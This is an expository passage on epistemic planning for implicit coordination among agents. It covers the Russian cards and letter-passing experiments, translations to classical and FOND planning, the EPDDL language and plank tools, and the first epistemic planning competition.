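Engesser and colleagues wrote one of the first planners for implicit coordination and tested it on two kinds of task. The first was the Russian cards problem, in which Alice and Bob each get three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Bob have to tell each other their hands through public announcements without revealing to Eve who holds any single card.

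Other researchers had already solved the problem from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer and verified a given solution from the players' viewpoints. Engesser and colleagues wanted their program to find a solution from Alice's viewpoint. There are 140 possible deals, each a separate world. Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, so she considers four worlds possible, one for each card that Eve might have.

Fixing the form of the plan kept the search manageable. Alice announces five possible hands, one of which is her own, and Bob then announces Eve's card. This leaves 46,376 possible first announcements and seven possible second ones. The planner needed about two hours and 600 MB of memory. In its solution, Alice announces that her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245.

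Suppose Bob holds 3, 4 and 5, and Eve holds 6. Each of the four false hands in Alice's announcement contains one of Bob's cards, so he rules them all out and knows the whole deal. Eve can rule out only the two hands that contain a 6, which leaves 012, 034 and 245. Every card from 0 to 5 appears in at least one of these hands and is missing from at least one, so she cannot tell who holds any of these cards. When Bob announces that Eve has card 6, Alice learns his hand, and Eve learns nothing new. Alice's announcement works whichever card Eve has.

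The second experiment enlarged the letter task. The agents formed randomly generated networks in which most links join near neighbours and a few are shortcuts, as in many social networks. An agent could hand the letter only to someone it was linked to. The MailTell version keeps the rules of the original letter example, so a fixed sequence is enough. In MailCheck, the harder version mentioned earlier, the plan has to branch. Engesser and colleagues ran 100 trials for each size.

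| Version | Agents | Average path length | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MailTell | 10 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| MailTell | 30 | 3.1 | 0.65 |
| MailTell | 50 | 3.6 | 5.02 |
| MailCheck | 10 | 10.4 | 0.02 |
| MailCheck | 20 | 21.7 | 1.14 |
| MailCheck | 30 | 33.2 | 38.76 |

In MailTell, the path length is the shortest distance from sender to addressee, and the shortcuts keep it from growing much. In MailCheck, it is the length of the shortest path through all the agents, since the addressee may be the last to get the letter. The time grows exponentially with this length, rising from 8.03 to 38.76 seconds when the number of agents went from 25 to 30.

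Reasoning about knowledge was not the main computational difficulty in either version. The model has one world for each possible addressee, and it never grows because the preconditions exclude each other. Engesser and colleagues calculate that the overhead is only linear compared with a direct search of the network. The main obstacle is the number of possible announcements in the card problem and the length of the plan in the letter problem, both of which classical planners also face.

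### Translating knowledge into ordinary planning

Classical planners have improved over decades, so translating an epistemic task into a form they can handle can speed up the search. *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, published in 2020, translates tasks into fully observable non-deterministic planning, where an action can have several outcomes and the agent sees which one has occurred. After Anne has put the key under the mat, the shift to Bob's perspective becomes an action with two outcomes, one with a key and one without. The plan has to succeed after both, so Bob's attempt alone is not enough. If Anne calls first, only the outcome with the key is left.

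This translation covers tasks in which actions never make the agents more uncertain. For these tasks, planning for implicit coordination has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary non-deterministic planning. The 2020 work includes a small case study of robots that do not know each other's destinations.

*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a simulated home, includes goals about what one agent knows about another's knowledge. In an example task, agent 1 is in a room with a bowl and a table and can send agent 0 two messages. The goal is that the bowl is on the table, a cabinet is open, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is.

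A compiler turns the last part of this goal into classical planning as follows.

1. It takes the physical fact inside the goal, that the bowl is on the table, and creates a new basic fact for each agent, "agent 0 knows it" and "agent 1 knows it".
2. It creates another basic fact for the nested part, "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it".
3. It provides actions that make such facts true, including one action for each message that agent 1 may send. Each of these uses up a token, so that the plan cannot contain more than two messages.
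4. It replaces the original goal with an ordinary list of facts.

A classical planner can then check whether the goal is reachable. The planner treats "agent 0 knows it" as a fact like any other, and nothing in the classical state requires that fact to agree with what agent 0 has seen or heard, so the added actions have to ensure that it does. The fact "Anne has told Bob" worked the same way in the classical version of the key story. Engesser and colleagues note that such translations also have to fix the depth of nesting in advance.

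Other planners keep ordinary states and compute each agent's beliefs from what it has observed. Most of them assume that a value stays the same while nobody observes it, but Hu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, let agents predict how unobserved values change. For instance, an agent that has seen a counter rise by one at every step can expect the counter to keep rising while the agent is away. They prove that the method is as efficient as earlier state-based planning and that the resulting beliefs obey the logic KD45. In tests on Grapevine, a standard task about agents who share secrets, the method handled nested beliefs about changing values, which earlier methods could not represent.

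### A planner on a robot

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann built their 2021 planner to run on a robot that works with a person. The robot observes its surroundings, computes a plan, carries out an action and then repeats the cycle. This cycle suits implicit coordination because the person never receives the plan and may do something else.

A planner of this kind has to recognise when two states look the same to an agent, because the agent must then act the same way in both. Comparing the models directly would miss most such cases, since the product update gives every world a new name. For example, a robot that steps forward and back again ends up with a model that looks different from its original one. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann therefore define sameness in terms of bisimilar worlds and give an algorithm that picks one representative of each group of states that an agent cannot tell apart.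 They compared the planner with an existing one and tested it with people on tasks such as the search for the cubes and the meeting in the narrow grid.

### A common language and the first competition

Until recently, epistemic planners were hard to compare because most had their own input language and handled a different part of the logic. Burigana and Fabiano's language, EPDDL, is meant to change this. Like a classical planning task, an EPDDL task has a domain, which describes the actions, and a problem, which gives the initial state and the goal. It also has a library of action types.

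An action's type determines who observes what. A public announcement reaches everyone. In a semi-private action, everyone knows that something is happening, but only some agents know which event occurs. In a private action, the other agents believe nothing is happening. Anne's call is public, while her placement of the key and Bob's attempt to take it are semi-private.

The library also records which part of the logic each task uses, so researchers can see whether a given planner supports it. The part used also affects whether a search will end. For example, if every action is public and has a single event, the number of worlds never grows, so plan existence is decidable.

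A set of C++ programs called plank reads an EPDDL task, checks it for errors and writes out a file that lists every fact, agent and concrete action, plus the initial state and the goal. It also contains a simple breadth-first planner and a validator, which checks whether a sequence of actions solves a task.

These tools were the basis of the first epistemic track of the International Planning Competition, which was part of the ICAPS planning conference in Dublin, from 26 June to 2 July. *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) called for planners in February. Under the rules of the International Epistemic Planning Competition, teams submitted their source code before they knew the problems, and the organisers ran it. Planners that do not use dynamic epistemic logic could take part by translating the tasks into their own format.

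A planner had to return a list of action names. An empty list meant the goal was already true, and "null" meant the planner had found no plan, though one might still exist. The organisers ranked the planners by how many tasks they solved correctly, then by how many they could handle, and then by the time and memory they used.

DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, won second place at the first International Epistemic Planning Competition. It is built on dynamic epistemic logic and uses a new form of heuristic search, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement by LISV, Djerroud's engineering laboratory at the University of Versailles.

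A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, so that the search can try promising states first. Classical planners often get the estimate by solving an easier version of the task, and Bolander gave this as one reason for studying very restricted kinds of epistemic planning. Another way is to train a neural network to make the estimate, using states from small tasks where a search has already found the distance to the goal. An epistemic state is a graph of worlds and links, so this calls for a network that takes graphs as input.

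### Adding the actor's knowledge to a task

The validator applies the standard definition of a plan, and the file it reads does not specify who owns each action. It therefore accepts [try-take] as a plan in the short version of the key story with Anne's announcement. The list [announce, try-take] is also valid, but plank's breadth-first planner checks shorter sequences first, so it returns [try-take], which Bob has no reason to carry out.

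A modeller can rule this plan out by putting the actor's knowledge into the preconditions, as in the earlier variant that required K_Bob m. Burigana and Fabiano do this in the private-move example, where the agent must know that the block is in its place and that nothing is on top of it or at its destination. For Bob, the right condition can be derived from the action. His attempt leaves him with the key if and only if it is under the mat or he already has it, so ((try-take))h is equivalent to m ∨ h. He therefore knows that his attempt will succeed if K_Bob(m ∨ h) is true, and this formula contains no action operators.

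If the modeller adds this formula to the preconditions of both events, try-take is no longer applicable at the start but becomes applicable after Anne's announcement, and [announce, try-take] becomes the shortest valid plan. As in the earlier variant, the action then no longer describes what Bob can physically do.

With a precondition about knowledge, the task no longer belongs to the fragment with purely physical preconditions. If the task also includes Anne's unseen placing of the key, its actions are not all separable either, so neither restriction guarantees that the search will end.

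The added condition can also be too strict. If Bob had to know that the key is in a box before opening that box, he couldn't open the five boxes by the door one after another, although he knows that doing so will get him the key. The condition he has to meet concerns the whole remaining plan and differs from plan to plan.

EPDDL also allows several designated worlds in the initial state, so a modeller can start from Bob's local state. But the validator then rejects both [try-take] and [announce, try-take], for the same reasons they failed the earlier tests from that state.

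The shift to Bob's perspective has to come after the announcement. No epistemic action can make this shift, because the product update designates a new world only if the old world was already designated. The modeller therefore needs a separate program that has a list of owners and applies the step-by-step test for implicitly coordinated plans. This program rejects [try-take] and accepts [announce, try-take].
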